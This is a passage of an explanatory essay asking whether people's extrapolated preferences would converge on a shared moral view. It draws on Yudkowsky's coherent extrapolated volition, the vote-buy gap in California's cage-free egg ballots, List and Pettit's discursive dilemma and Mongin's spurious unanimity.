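# Would people's extrapolated preferences converge on a shared moral view?

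## What it means to extrapolate what people want

People often want things they would not want if they knew more, reasoned better or had thought longer. A person's extrapolated preferences are what she would want after such improvements. An idealising procedure is the rule that specifies which improvements she gets, in what order, and how far they go. Philosophers use extrapolated preferences in theories of what is good for someone and of what is right.

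Extrapolating the preferences of more than one person raises two questions. The first is whether different people's extrapolated preferences would converge (come to agree) on a single moral view, meaning a ranking of outcomes or acts as better or worse overall. The second is whether what a population wants as a whole would match what its members want on reflection. These questions belong partly to metaethics, which studies what moral claims are and what could make them true, and partly to social choice theory, which studies how a group can get from many people's preferences to one decision. If people would converge, anyone acting on behalf of many people could aim at the shared view without taking sides among them. Otherwise, somebody has to choose how to combine the differing views, and people will disagree about that choice too.

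### From facts to values

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a proposal for what aim to give a very powerful AI, starts from an easy case. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him, because he asked for it only to get the diamond. If he knew where the diamond was, he would ask for box B.

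Few people would deny that Fred, in some sense, wants box B. He wants the diamond throughout, which box holds it is a matter of fact, and he would agree as soon as he saw inside the boxes. But knowing what someone would want does not settle how to respond, or by itself give anyone permission to act on it. Yudkowsky's list of possible responses includes advising Fred to ask for box B, quietly moving the diamond into box A, and letting him make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time.

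Correcting a person's reasoning is a larger step. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to get a banana using an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, they would see that three ropes and a teddy bear are enough. This is close to the case of the boxes, because the person's aim stays the same. A lot of reasoning about how to live is different. A man might believe that all deliberate killing is wrong, that his country was right to fight its last war, and that fighting a war means killing deliberately. If he reasons better, he will see that he cannot keep all three beliefs. Better reasoning will not settle which one he should drop, and another man with the same beliefs might resolve the conflict differently. An idealising procedure must either leave the choice to him, in whatever state of mind he is in at the time, or include a rule for resolving the conflict, which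 people can reasonably dispute.

The most disputed step is changing what a person values. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. If he hated less, he would give up the plan and look back on it with horror. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's extrapolated preferences do not include killing Steve.

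Fred reached that result because the procedure weakened one of his feelings and kept another, not because he learned anything about Steve. Yudkowsky justifies this on the grounds that Fred himself wishes to be free of hatred. Most readers will welcome the result in Fred's case, but the same rule would remove the pity of a man who is ashamed of his soft heart and wishes he were ruthless. Yudkowsky guesses that most people have some wish to be kinder, but admits that he has only intuition to go on.

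Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, allow that we can make sense of what a person would prefer with better information, and perhaps of what she would come to want if she thought harder about what she values. But people also drift, deliberately take up a new way of life, or adapt to surroundings that may be oppressive or addictive. They argue that after such a change, the new preferences are in no sense more informed or more rational than the old ones. A procedure that allows these changes needs a test for telling growth from damage, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see no obvious way to draw that line.

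Yudkowsky grades extrapolations by distance, which is roughly how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At short distance, she would readily agree. At medium distance, she would agree only after a long education and much argument, and he places Fred's change of heart about Steve there. At long distance, she would find the result incomprehensible. He thinks ordinary people should stop at short distance when they try to help one another. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept that, because people are bad at judging each other's deeper wishes and too fond of interfering with others "for their own good".

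The result of a long extrapolation can also depend on the order or circumstances in which a person encounters the considerations, a problem called path dependence. In one version of his example, Yudkowsky makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who would need years of schooling before he could design an AI. Yudkowsky expects that versions of Fred whose lives had gone slightly differently would write different designs. If extrapolating the same person can lead to different preferences, it is not obvious which ones count as his extrapolated preferences.

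How much this matters depends partly on one's metaethics. Moral realists think some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. For them, a good way of reflecting leads people towards those truths, and two people who reach contradictory conclusions cannot both be right. Subjectivists think what is good depends on a person's own attitudes, actual or idealised. If it depends on idealised attitudes, Fred can be wrong today about what is good by his own standard, but there is no further moral truth to check the idealising procedure against.

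### What a person prefers and what she thinks best

"What Fred would want" is still ambiguous, because people rank their options in more than one way. Suppose Ana, a worn-out nurse, has a week's leave. A week at the seaside would be best for her. She thinks spending the week at an understaffed free clinic would be morally best. All things considered, she prefers to help her brother move house and sleep for the remaining two days. That option ranks second when she considers only herself and second when she considers only morality, but first when she weighs both. She can judge the clinic morally best and still prefer to help her brother without being confused or insincere.

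A person's all-things-considered preference is what she prefers when everything is counted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues contrast this with a welfare preference, which concerns only how her own life goes. They warn that survey answers can easily lead researchers to mistake one kind for the other. In their hypothetical example, researchers ask users whether they would personally enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The answers are decent evidence of what users would enjoy, but poor evidence of whether they think such a model ought to exist, given the law and the effect on writers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include moral judgement in all-things-considered preferences, whereas Ana's week shows that a person's preference can differ from her moral judgement.

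The gap matters for convergence because people could agree about what is morally best and still disagree a good deal about what to do. Ana and a colleague could reflect until they held exactly the same moral view and still want different things all things considered, because she would favour her brother and he would favour his own family.

People can also learn what is best without coming to want it. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, explains this using the philosophical distinction between wanting the good *de re* and wanting it *de dicto*. In its example, Alice wants to help the poor and believes that this is the best thing to do. If she would carry on as before after learning that something else was better, she wants the good *de re*, meaning that she cares about the poor and happens to think helping them is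 best. If she would change course, she wants the good *de dicto*, meaning that she wants to do whatever is in fact best, and so also has a reason to find out what that is. If someone wants the good only *de re*, reflection could correct all their moral opinions without changing their aims.

### What a population wants

The phrase "what the population wants" can mean at least three different things. Suppose, for example, that nearly everyone in a town says grown children should take their ageing parents into their homes.

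In one sense, the answer is the moral consensus that the townspeople now express, which anyone can find out by asking them. But people say what their neighbours expect to hear, and many of the townspeople may never have thought about the matter.

In another sense, what the town wants is some combination of what its members would each want after reflecting separately. Some might decide that paid carers do the job better, while others might hold to the old duty more firmly than before. Turning their preferences or judgements into one collective choice requires an aggregation rule, and different rules can give different answers for the same residents.

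What the town wants can also mean what its people would conclude if they reflected together. The daughters who do most of the caring would say what they give up to do it. Some of the parents might admit that they would rather live alone. People would change their minds because of what they heard, and might end up with a view that few of them would have reached on their own.

Yudkowsky favours extrapolating people together rather than separately. His proposal asks what people would wish if they "had grown up farther together", and he objects to extrapolating the person someone would become by making all her decisions alone in a padded cell. He wants the extrapolation to be accurate, and people do influence one another. He also hopes that company makes them kinder. Finally, he doubts that separate extrapolation makes sense for everyone. A six-month-old has no idea that it is supposed to grow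 into an adult human being. Its parents hold that idea, so extrapolating from the infant's mind alone might turn it into something else.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give another reason to doubt that we can extrapolate each person's preferences separately and combine them afterwards. Some preferences are entirely about other people, as when a parent cares how a child's life goes, and social norms help form many others. But they add that much social influence is oppressive. The townspeople might persuade each other to sympathize with the daughters, or they might shame the daughters into silence. Modeling people reflecting together therefore requires deciding which kinds of influence to allow, which again means distinguishing growth from damage, this time for a whole town.

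### Where reflection might end

If everyone reflected at length under some idealising procedure, each person might still reach a different moral view. This could happen because people start from different convictions and have no shared reason to give them up. It could also happen because their moral views contain free parameters, which are questions that a view has to answer but that facts and consistency don't settle, such as how much extra weight to give to the worst off.

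A second possibility is that humans would agree with each other but not with other minds. Their shared evolutionary history left nearly all humans attached to their children, resentful of cheats and averse to pain. If these attitudes mostly survive reflection, people might agree about a great deal. A creature that evolved to be solitary and indifferent to its young could reason just as well and reach different moral views.

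The remaining possibility is that any reflective mind would agree. Wei Dai's *Six plausible meta-ethical alternatives* includes a version of this, in which most intelligent beings have similar preferences because there are facts about what one should prefer, just as there are facts about which rule for making decisions one should use. In this version, species that manage to build civilisations across galaxies tend to discover these facts, with occasional exceptions such as a mind that cares only about making paperclips. Wei Dai presents this as one of six plausible options and does not claim to know that it is true. Yudkowsky considered a related idea, that there is a single unifying theory that is the same for everyone, and thought it "quite unlikely". He expected that people would have to find the answer by making the decision.

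Moral realism could be true even if some reflective minds disagreed, because they might be unable to grasp certain moral truths, or might grasp them and not care. Subjectivism is also compatible with agreement, since people with similar enough attitudes would end up wanting the same things without any independent truth to guide them. Convergence is therefore weaker evidence for realism than it may look, and claims of convergence mean little unless they include who converges, on what, and how closely.

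People can also agree on a procedure, or on what to avoid, without agreeing on what is best. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that everyone might, on reflection, prefer a policy giving copyright holders a right to veto the copying of their work, once they understood its costs and benefits. People could accept such a rule while valuing quite different things. Agreeing on what to avoid is usually easier. Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that covered the solar system with paperclips.

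People with different values can also agree on means, at least for a while. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants will both vote for better hospitals, because good health serves either aim. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this kind of agreement to end as people come to have all the health and wealth they can use and turn to what each values for its own sake. A life arranged for the greatest possible pleasure might become something like undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy.

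## Cage-free eggs: when a population votes for what its members do not buy

In November 2008 Californians passed Proposition 2, a ballot initiative that required farmers to give laying hens, veal calves and sows enough room to stand up, lie down, turn around and stretch their limbs. It won about 63% of the vote, 8,203,769 to 4,731,738 (UC Law SF, 2008). Few of those voters were buying cage-free eggs. In *Why don't people vote like they shop?*, the agricultural economist Jayson Lusk puts the cage-free share of Californian egg purchases at the time at 5 to 10%. Bovay and Sumner (2013) report that specialty eggs of all kinds made up only 3.8% of the national market in January 2010, and they cite a retail premium for cage-free eggs of about a dollar a dozen, or 56%.

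Proposition 12, which Californians passed in November 2018, went further and banned the sale of eggs from hens kept in any kind of cage. *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) puts the yes vote at about 61%. It reports from shop scanner data that 14 or 15% of the eggs sold in California that year were cage-free, and that a dozen cage-free eggs cost $1.37 more than a dozen from caged hens. In the average voting precinct, the yes vote was 47 percentage points higher than the cage-free share.

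Economists call this the vote-buy gap. Part of it may arise because a vote share counts people while a market share counts eggs, which gives more weight to households that eat more eggs, but that can hardly explain 47 points. Vukina and colleagues describe a similar gap in Michigan, which voted 64 to 36 in 1976 for compulsory deposits on drinks containers, when returnable containers made up less than 15% of beer purchases and less than 25% of soft drink purchases. The gap does not appear everywhere, though. They also cite a Swedish study of genetically modified food that found no difference between what people would pay to avoid it themselves and what they would pay to have it banned.

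Californians' votes and grocery purchases suggest different preferences about how hens should be treated. Which preference would survive if people knew more and thought longer depends on why their votes and purchases differ.

### Why people vote one way and buy another

Perhaps the voters and the buyers are different people. Vegans vote but don't buy eggs, and Modern Farmer's *Voting One Way, Eating Another* (2013) reports that some in the egg industry suspected voters were more sympathetic to animals than the average shopper. If so, the gap between votes and purchases would be an ordinary disagreement between people. Extrapolation would have no conflict within individuals to resolve, and voters and buyers would each keep their preferences unless reflection changed them.

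Vegans are too few to explain much of the gap, since 94% of American households buy eggs, according to an industry figure in WATTAgNet's *Do voters know the increased cost of cage free eggs*. Stronger evidence comes from *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019), which reproduced the gap within individuals. Participants chose among real snacks for real money: a more expensive cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper one made with eggs from caged hens, a snack without animal products, or nothing. They were then put into groups and voted on whether to ban the cheaper cookie for their whole group. If the ban passed, they chose again from what was left. In the control condition, about 80% of those who had just chosen the cheaper cookie voted to ban it.

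One explanation is that a single purchase changes very little, while a ban applies to everyone. Suppose Maria would pay one cent to prevent the sale of any given dozen eggs from caged hens, and she and a thousand other households in her town each buy a dozen. If she switches to cage-free eggs, she pays $1.37 more and prevents one sale, which is worth one cent to her. If the town bans caged eggs, she pays the same $1.37, but the ban prevents 1,001 sales, which is worth $10.01 to her. So she buys caged eggs but votes for the ban, without any change in her preferences.

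Vukina and colleagues build their model on this reasoning. Let λ be how much a person minds each dozen from caged hens, whoever buys it, *d* the price difference, and *N* the number of other people who buy caged eggs. She buys cage-free eggs only if λ is greater than *d*, but supports a ban whenever λ is greater than *d*/(1 + *N*). When *N* is large, almost anyone who minds at all will support the ban. If this explanation is right, extrapolation keeps both the voter's preference and the buyer's, because they are the same preference applied to two choices. Maria's purchases would then be very poor evidence of what she thinks about cages.

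The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the reasoning behind it. Vukina and colleagues tested the model on 18,837 California precincts. As the model predicts, the gap was larger where cage-free eggs were relatively more expensive and smaller where more voters belonged to right-leaning parties. But higher prices would deter shoppers under almost any explanation of the gap, and conservative precincts would probably vote against the measure anyway. The model's more distinctive prediction is that the gap grows with the number of people a ban covers. Vukina and colleagues acknowledge that a single statewide vote cannot test this.

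The cookie experiment could test the prediction that the gap grows with group size, because people voted in groups of roughly five or fifty. Lusk reports in *Why don't we vote like we shop?* that the gap was larger in the small groups. This may count only weakly against the model, which predicts a modest difference between the two group sizes. In the formula that Vukina and colleagues derive, four buyers of caged eggs already produce 80% of the gap that an unlimited number would, and forty produce about 98%. Still, the model does not explain why the gap was larger in the small groups.

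Another explanation is that a single vote has almost no effect on what the voter pays for eggs. In *Democracy and Decision* (1993), Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky argued that people in large elections vote expressively, for the satisfaction of taking a side, because they have almost no chance of changing the result. Vukina and colleagues cite one estimate that Proposition 2 and its companion rules raised egg prices by $0.48 to $1.08 a dozen. The average Californian eats 300 eggs a year, so the increase would cost her $12 to $27 annually. If she has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election, the expected annual cost of voting yes is less than a hundredth of a cent, and even slight satisfaction from voting for kindness would outweigh it.

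This explanation also predicts a larger gap in larger groups, and here the cookie experiment is a fairer test. In a group of five whose other members are equally likely to vote either way, a single vote decides the outcome three times in eight. People in the small groups therefore risked losing the cheaper cookie by voting for the ban, and they voted for it anyway. In a separate experiment, which the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago summarises, participants' willingness to vote for redistribution within their group did not vary with the group's size. Their willingness to give on their own fell as groups grew, except when each giver was matched with a particular recipient. In that case, they gave about as readily as they voted. Expressive voting may still matter in a real electorate of thirteen million, which no laboratory can reproduce, but these results give it little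 support.

If a vote is expressive, we have to extrapolate by asking how the voter would choose if her vote alone settled the matter and she knew it would cost her $12 to $27 a year. If she would still vote yes, the preference she expressed in her vote survives. If she would switch to no, her purchases better reflected what she prefers all things considered. She might still sincerely believe that cages are wrong, just as Ana could think the clinic was the best use of her week and spend it elsewhere.

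People tend to explain the gap by saying that shoppers don't know what they are buying. When Lusk asked the public about the 2008 vote in an open-ended survey question, 27% of respondents gave some version of this answer, twice as many as mentioned price, while 46% had no idea or gave no clear answer. Hardly anyone suggested that a single purchase changes too little. If shoppers are mistaken in this way, extrapolation keeps the voter's preference and corrects the buyer's, as it corrects Fred's request for the wrong box. Paul and colleagues found qualified support for this explanation. But even when they told people clearly which eggs were in each cookie, the share voting for the ban was still 15 to 20 percentage points above the market share of the cage-free snacks.

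Voters can be ignorant too. Proposition 2 set no minimum space for hens, and the state later required 116 square inches per bird, which farmers could meet with larger cages holding 60 hens. So anyone who thought in 2008 that they were voting for cage-free eggs was wrong. A better-informed voter might have wanted a stricter law or been put off by the price.

Information does not necessarily bring people together. In *Consumer Beliefs, Knowledge, and Willingness-to-Pay for Sustainability-Related Poultry Production Practices* (Lusk 2018), over 2,000 American egg buyers made simulated purchases after seeing different information about cage-free eggs. The information tended to raise the average amount people would pay, even when it was fairly critical of cage-free production. In the two versions with graphics, however, the median fell, and the variance was four to six times as large as in the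 group that got no information. So some people became willing to pay a lot more, while the typical buyer became willing to pay less. A short information sheet supplies far less knowledge than an idealising procedure would, and what people will pay for eggs is not their moral view. Even so, we should not assume that people disagree about hens mainly because they lack the facts.

Some people know the facts and would like somebody else to pay. In *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money*, Norwood, Tonsor and Lusk (2019) asked more than 3,500 people about hypothetical social causes. Most chose a mix of government action and private giving, but close to 20% would vote for a law and donate nothing. In *Putting Your Money Where Your Political Mouth Is*, a note from AAEA, the American agricultural economists' association, Norwood says that most of this group wanted something done at other people's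 expense, while others thought government would do the job better or that taxes were more practical. With eggs, voters bear part of the cost themselves. In the cookie experiment, between 22 and 43% of those who had bought a cookie before the ban bought nothing once only the more expensive one was left. They may have been content to go without, or may not have thought about the price when they voted.

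Paul and colleagues found no strong support for the other explanations, which leaves the possibility that people have different preferences in the shop and in the voting booth, more selfish when they buy and more public-spirited when they vote. This restates the puzzle more than it solves it. To extrapolate a person's preferences, we would have to work out which one they would stand by after noticing the conflict. A shopper who means to buy cage-free eggs but keeps giving in to the lower price might be glad of a ban that took away the temptation, in which case the preference they voted for would survive. Someone else might decide that he had voted to feel virtuous and that the hens were never worth a dollar to him, and then he would keep the preference he showed in the shop.

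### A group can contradict itself when none of its members does

Some such gaps could remain even if everyone were well informed, sincere and consistent. Suppose three people have each thought hard about three claims. P is the claim that an animal's pain matters as much as a human's. Q is the claim that farming causes animals great pain. R is the claim that farming should end. All three people accept that R is true exactly if P and Q are both true.

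| | P: animal pain matters as much as ours | Q: farming causes great pain | R: farming should end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's views are logically consistent. Ben thinks animals matter but that farms treat them well enough, while Carla thinks farms are dreadful for animals but that animals matter less than we do. Yet majorities accept P and Q and reject the conclusion that follows from them. The group votes no if we ask only whether farming should end, but we get yes if we ask about the two premises and draw the conclusion ourselves.

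Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, extend it to any group that has to take a position on connected questions, and call it the discursive dilemma. One of their examples is starker than the farming case. Three employees are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work, and that they could bear the loss of pay. But each employee rejects a different premise, so all three oppose buying the device. If the group decided by majority vote on each premise, it would buy the device even though every member thinks it should not.

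List and Pettit then prove that no voting rule that meets some modest-looking conditions can solve the problem. The theorem applies to groups of two or more people who answer yes or no to at least two independent claims, P and Q, to their conjunction, "P and Q", and to the negation of that conjunction. It assumes that each member's judgements are complete (for every claim on the list, she accepts either it or its negation), consistent (she never accepts both) and deductively closed (she accepts whatever follows from what she already accepts).

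The rule has to meet three conditions. Universal domain requires it to give a result for every combination of judgements such people could hold. Anonymity requires that the result not depend on who holds which set of judgements. Systematicity requires the rule to treat all claims alike, so that if exactly the same people accept two claims, the group accepts both or rejects both. List and Pettit proved that no rule meeting all three conditions always gives group judgements that are themselves complete, consistent and deductively closed.

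The farming case shows why. Two of the three people accept P, two accept Q, and two accept the negation of R. The rule may not favour particular people or claims, so it must accept all three of these claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, the group believes P and Q while denying R, which follows from them. If it rejects them, completeness forces the group to accept R, because it has rejected R's negation. But R entails P, which the group has also rejected. Requiring a two-thirds majority doesn't help, because each claim already has one. Requiring unanimity avoids the contradiction only by leaving the group with no view on P, Q or R.

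Better reasoning by each member doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that they reason perfectly. If Anna, Ben and Carla rechecked their logic, the majority would still accept P and Q and reject R. To escape the problem, some of them have to change their minds about the premises. Q is largely a factual matter, so visiting enough farms might settle it. P is a moral claim. The debate about convergence is over whether reflection would settle such claims, and even professional ethicists still disagree about eating meat.

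Anna, Ben and Carla could reach consistent majority views without agreeing on everything. List and Pettit describe a weaker condition under which majority voting always gives a consistent result. An odd number of people must be able to stand in a line so that, for each claim, everyone who accepts it is on one side and everyone who rejects it is on the other. The majority then agrees on every claim with the person in the middle, whose own views are consistent. Anna, Ben and Carla can't form such a line. But if Carla came to share Ben's view that farms treat animals well enough, they could stand in the order Anna, Ben, Carla. The majority would then agree with Ben on every claim, although the three would still disagree about whether animal pain matters as much as ours.

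If people don't come that close, someone must choose which condition to give up. The group could give up anonymity by letting one member have the last word. It could also give up systematicity by voting only on the premises and accepting whatever follows. In the farming case, the group would then declare that the population wants to end farming, even though two of its three members, after as much reflection as they want, think farming should continue. Someone would also have to decide which claims count as premises, because Carla might be surer that farming is acceptable than she is of any general principle about pain, and want to reason backwards from there. Bargaining or adding up utilities would take account of how strongly people want each outcome, but it would not settle which of these claims the group should believe.

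### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Under the Pareto principle, a standard assumption in welfare economics, society should prefer one option to another if everyone in it does. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that the principle has no force when people hold the same preference for conflicting reasons, which he calls spurious unanimity.

In his example, everyone in a poor country with old traditions wants a bridge to a rich, fast-modernising neighbour, but for different reasons. Some expect it to bring in so many foreign goods and businesses that the old way of life will disappear, and they look forward to that. The rest love the old way of life and want the bridge for the extra convenience. They expect hardly any foreign businesses to come to so small a country.

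A hypothetical example shows how fragile this agreement is. Suppose the modernisers put the chance that the bridge will end the old way of life at 90%, and value that outcome at 10 and a merely convenient bridge at 1. The bridge's expected value to them is 9.1. The traditionalists put the chance at 5% and value the same outcomes at −10 and 1, so its expected value to them is 0.45. Both groups prefer the bridge to no bridge, which they value at zero. If they all learned that the true chance is 50%, the expected value would fall to 5.5 for the modernisers and −4.5 for the traditionalists, who would then oppose the bridge.

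The majority against cages may have included some people like this. Several respondents to Lusk's survey mentioned food safety and health. If voters learned that cages don't make eggs less safe, those who opposed cages only on safety grounds would no longer have a reason to vote yes, but those who opposed them for the hens' sake would not change their minds.

People can agree on something false even when their reasons don't conflict. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is probably even, counting zero as even. Someone who drew a white ball will say no, because the other person probably drew a black one. If both say no, the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so he should conclude that the total is even,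 the opposite of what they told him. If they had heard each other's answers, they would have changed their minds too. Extrapolating each person's preferences separately and then combining the results could fail in the same way, by missing what people would have learned from one another.

More knowledge would correct the mistakes about the urn and the bridge. But Mongin thinks unanimity can be spurious even when everyone knows all the relevant facts. In another version of the example, everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The people Mongin calls cynics want the old way of life gone but would rather the poor stayed poor, since richer people make more political demands. Those he calls sentimentalists want to help the poor but are sorry to lose the old way of life. Each group thinks the effect it likes outweighs the one it dislikes, so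 everyone again supports the bridge. Mongin argues that someone deciding on the country's behalf still isn't bound to build it, because she can't endorse both sets of reasons and the Pareto principle gives her no way to choose between them.

This version is harder to accept than the first. Everyone knows what they are getting and thinks the bridge is worth its drawbacks, so refusing to build it would leave them all worse off by their own standards. Their agreement seems a good enough reason to build it, but it doesn't show that they share a moral view. If someone proposed a ferry that would make the poor more comfortable and leave the old way of life intact, the sentimentalists would prefer the ferry, while the cynics would still want the bridge.

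## Coherent extrapolated volition: acting only where people's wishes agree

Someone has to decide whether Mongin's country builds its bridge, even if its people want it for conflicting reasons. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), is an attempt to act on behalf of everyone alive without settling every such conflict. A very powerful AI would work out people's extrapolated preferences, which he calls their volition, act on them only where people strongly agree, and leave people's options open elsewhere. This requires people to agree on enough for the AI to do something useful, but not on a whole moral view.

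### The four improvements

The idealising procedure improves people in four ways. They know more, as when Fred learns which box holds the diamond. They think faster, which Yudkowsky takes to include thinking smarter, with more neurons or computing power. They become more the people they wished they were, as when Fred loses the hatred he hopes to be free of. And they have "grown up farther together", influencing one another as they develop.

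The third improvement can make people easier or harder to predict. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City, but would predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person. Someone who hasn't decided what kind of person to become is much harder to predict, because hundreds of later choices may depend on that decision.

It also needs a standard for what counts as a better person, and Yudkowsky wants to take that standard from the person herself. This risks circularity, because we can't ask what she would think if she were wiser without already knowing what wisdom is. His solution is to ask what she would mean by wisdom if she knew more and thought faster, make her wiser in that sense, and ask again. He thinks the answers can settle after enough rounds, but two people who start with different ideas of wisdom might settle on different answers.

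People can also influence the procedure itself. The AI would check whether Fred wants a desire to count before working out what follows from it, and people's extrapolated preferences could replace the whole procedure. Yudkowsky therefore treats CEV as a starting point for finding out which constitution, procedure or other arrangement people would want next.

### How much agreement is enough

The AI can't act on a preference unless it can tell that people would have it. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for how unpredictable a preference is. If there is a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can work out in advance, his preference has some spread. He uses "muddle" for self-contradiction. Fred's preference is muddled if he would refuse a banana when he had one and complain when he didn't. Distance, as before, is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred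 as he is now.

People's preferences cohere on a question when many people strongly agree about it, their preferences have little spread or muddle, and nobody strongly disagrees. This isn't a majority vote, and Yudkowsky says a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10%. A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, applies this to animals. It argues that most people would gain very little from hurting animals in a world with such a powerful AI, so a small group who strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it.

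Counting strength of preference can also give power to a cruel minority. In a note he added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky discusses Thomas Cederborg's objection to one way of bargaining between different views, in which a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if the bargaining fails. Suppose that, as dictator, 99 out of 100 people would each create a world worth 1 to everyone, while the hundredth would create a hell worth −100 to everyone but himself. The random draw is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to each of the others. They would be slightly better off with nothing, so he could demand everything in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky agrees that this is reason enough not to use a random dictator as the starting point for bargaining.

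List and Pettit's theorem assumes that a group must take a position on every claim it considers. CEV allows the group to take no position, which is one way out of the discursive dilemma. But the problem can recur when the AI acts on less than unanimous agreement. Suppose twenty people consider an argument with twenty premises, and each rejects a different one. Every premise has 95% support, yet no one accepts them all. Yudkowsky gives no figure for how much agreement is enough, and any threshold below 100% would allow cases like this if the AI considered premises one at a time.

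He does say that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing something about. Suppose a thousand futures are possible. If people want to avoid ten of them, the AI only has to rule out those ten, but if they want it to steer towards a particular ten, it has to rule out the other 990. The more futures the AI would rule out, the more agreement it needs before it acts.

Spread, muddle and distance also count more heavily against positive action than against preventing something. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% probability that our very distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this might not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the prediction is wrong, protecting cheesecakes is a much smaller mistake than filling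 people's lives with them.

Yudkowsky doubted these rules before he finished the paper. He worried that if people had to compromise on every change to the procedure, they could never get rid of a bad rule the programmers had chosen, including the rule requiring compromise. So he suggested that a large enough majority might be able to rewrite the procedure entirely. The rules about agreement would then be part of a society people might choose to live in, and might not belong in the starting procedure. This makes the programmers' mistakes easier to correct but weakens the protection for anyone in the minority at that first stage.

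### Extinction and the good life

Opposition to human extinction passes all of these tests. Nearly everyone would readily agree they don't want a machine to kill them and everyone they know. The preference is strong and predictable, and the AI only has to prevent something. People might have different reasons. A parent might want her children to live, and a monk might think humanity has religious duties to carry out, but both would want the AI to stop the machine.

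Even here agreement isn't quite universal. Tomasik, whose main concern is suffering, writes in *CEV: a utilitarian critique* that CEV could be bad on balance if it made an AI less likely to turn everything into paperclips, because a paperclip future might contain far less suffering than one that humanity directed. He isn't sure of this, and he later became more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV. A few people with his concerns would not outweigh billions who strongly want to live.

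People may not agree, however, on the best way to live. Suppose that after reflection, 40% of people are sure that the best life is one of contemplation, 35% that it is raising a family, and 25% that it is having as much pleasure as possible. Their wishes don't cohere in favour of any of these lives, so the AI shouldn't steer people towards one. Each group could easily muster enough opposition to stop another group's ideal from becoming compulsory.

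Arbital compares these disagreements to disagreements about pizza toppings. The AI should stop a paperclip-making machine from destroying people, but let them choose their own toppings. That works well if the contemplatives only want to be left to contemplate, but not if they think a galaxy full of pleasure-seekers is a terrible waste. A commenter on Arbital points out that many people have preferences about what happens in the world as well as about their own lives. Satisfying those preferences takes resources that others want to use differently, so letting each person choose for herself gives some people what they want and others much less.

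### Reflecting alone and reflecting together

Extrapolating people together is more realistic than extrapolating them separately, and it may make them kinder, as Yudkowsky hopes. It can also produce agreement that wouldn't otherwise exist. For example, a thousand villagers might consider whether they owe more to their parents or to their children. Each side has a good argument, and each villager tends to keep whichever view she hears defended first. If the AI extrapolates the villagers separately, with the order of the arguments chosen at random for each, about half will end up on each side. Repeating the process will change which villagers hold which view, but the split will stay roughly even.

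Now suppose the AI extrapolates the villagers together. The first to make up her mind persuades her neighbours, and they persuade theirs, until all thousand agree. If somebody else had spoken first, all thousand might have agreed on the opposite view. The disagreement that was between villagers is now between different runs of the process.

If the AI looked at only one run, it would see perfect agreement. Yudkowsky's rules should prevent this mistake, because they require the AI to consider the whole range of ways that people might develop. It would find a lot of spread in the villagers' preferences and would not act on the matter. When people agree because they have told each other something relevant, as the two people drawing balls from Mongin's urn could have done, they should reach the same answer in nearly every run. Agreement that comes from mutual influence is more trustworthy when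 it doesn't depend on who spoke first.

But predictable agreement can also come from bullying. If one powerful family frightened the villagers into agreeing in every run, their agreement would have no spread. Yudkowsky says that people's extrapolated preferences may rule out some kinds of social influence, such as trashy television. Readers discussed how this would work in the comments on Soares (2022), *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, which argues that a small group building a very powerful AI should not use it to impose its own values on everyone. One commenter worried that people in the extrapolation would threaten and extort one another. Another replied that CEV means idealised reflection, not just a simulation of people living together for a long time. The first then asked what "idealised" meant, since deciding what counts as coercion already involves values that some people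 would reject. The second agreed that a process which prevented coercion would be an improvement, but admitted to not having a complete theory.

Yudkowsky also favors starting with the group because it can decide to give each person control over her own life. If the AI instead starts by giving each person her own wish, the programmers have to fix the rules for how those wishes interact, and nobody can change them later. Committed libertarians will object that the group never had the right to decide for them. Yudkowsky concedes that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a procedure that allows coercion. He isn't sure whether it is correct, so he prefers the group procedure, which he thinks will be easier to change.

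### Would different people want similar things?

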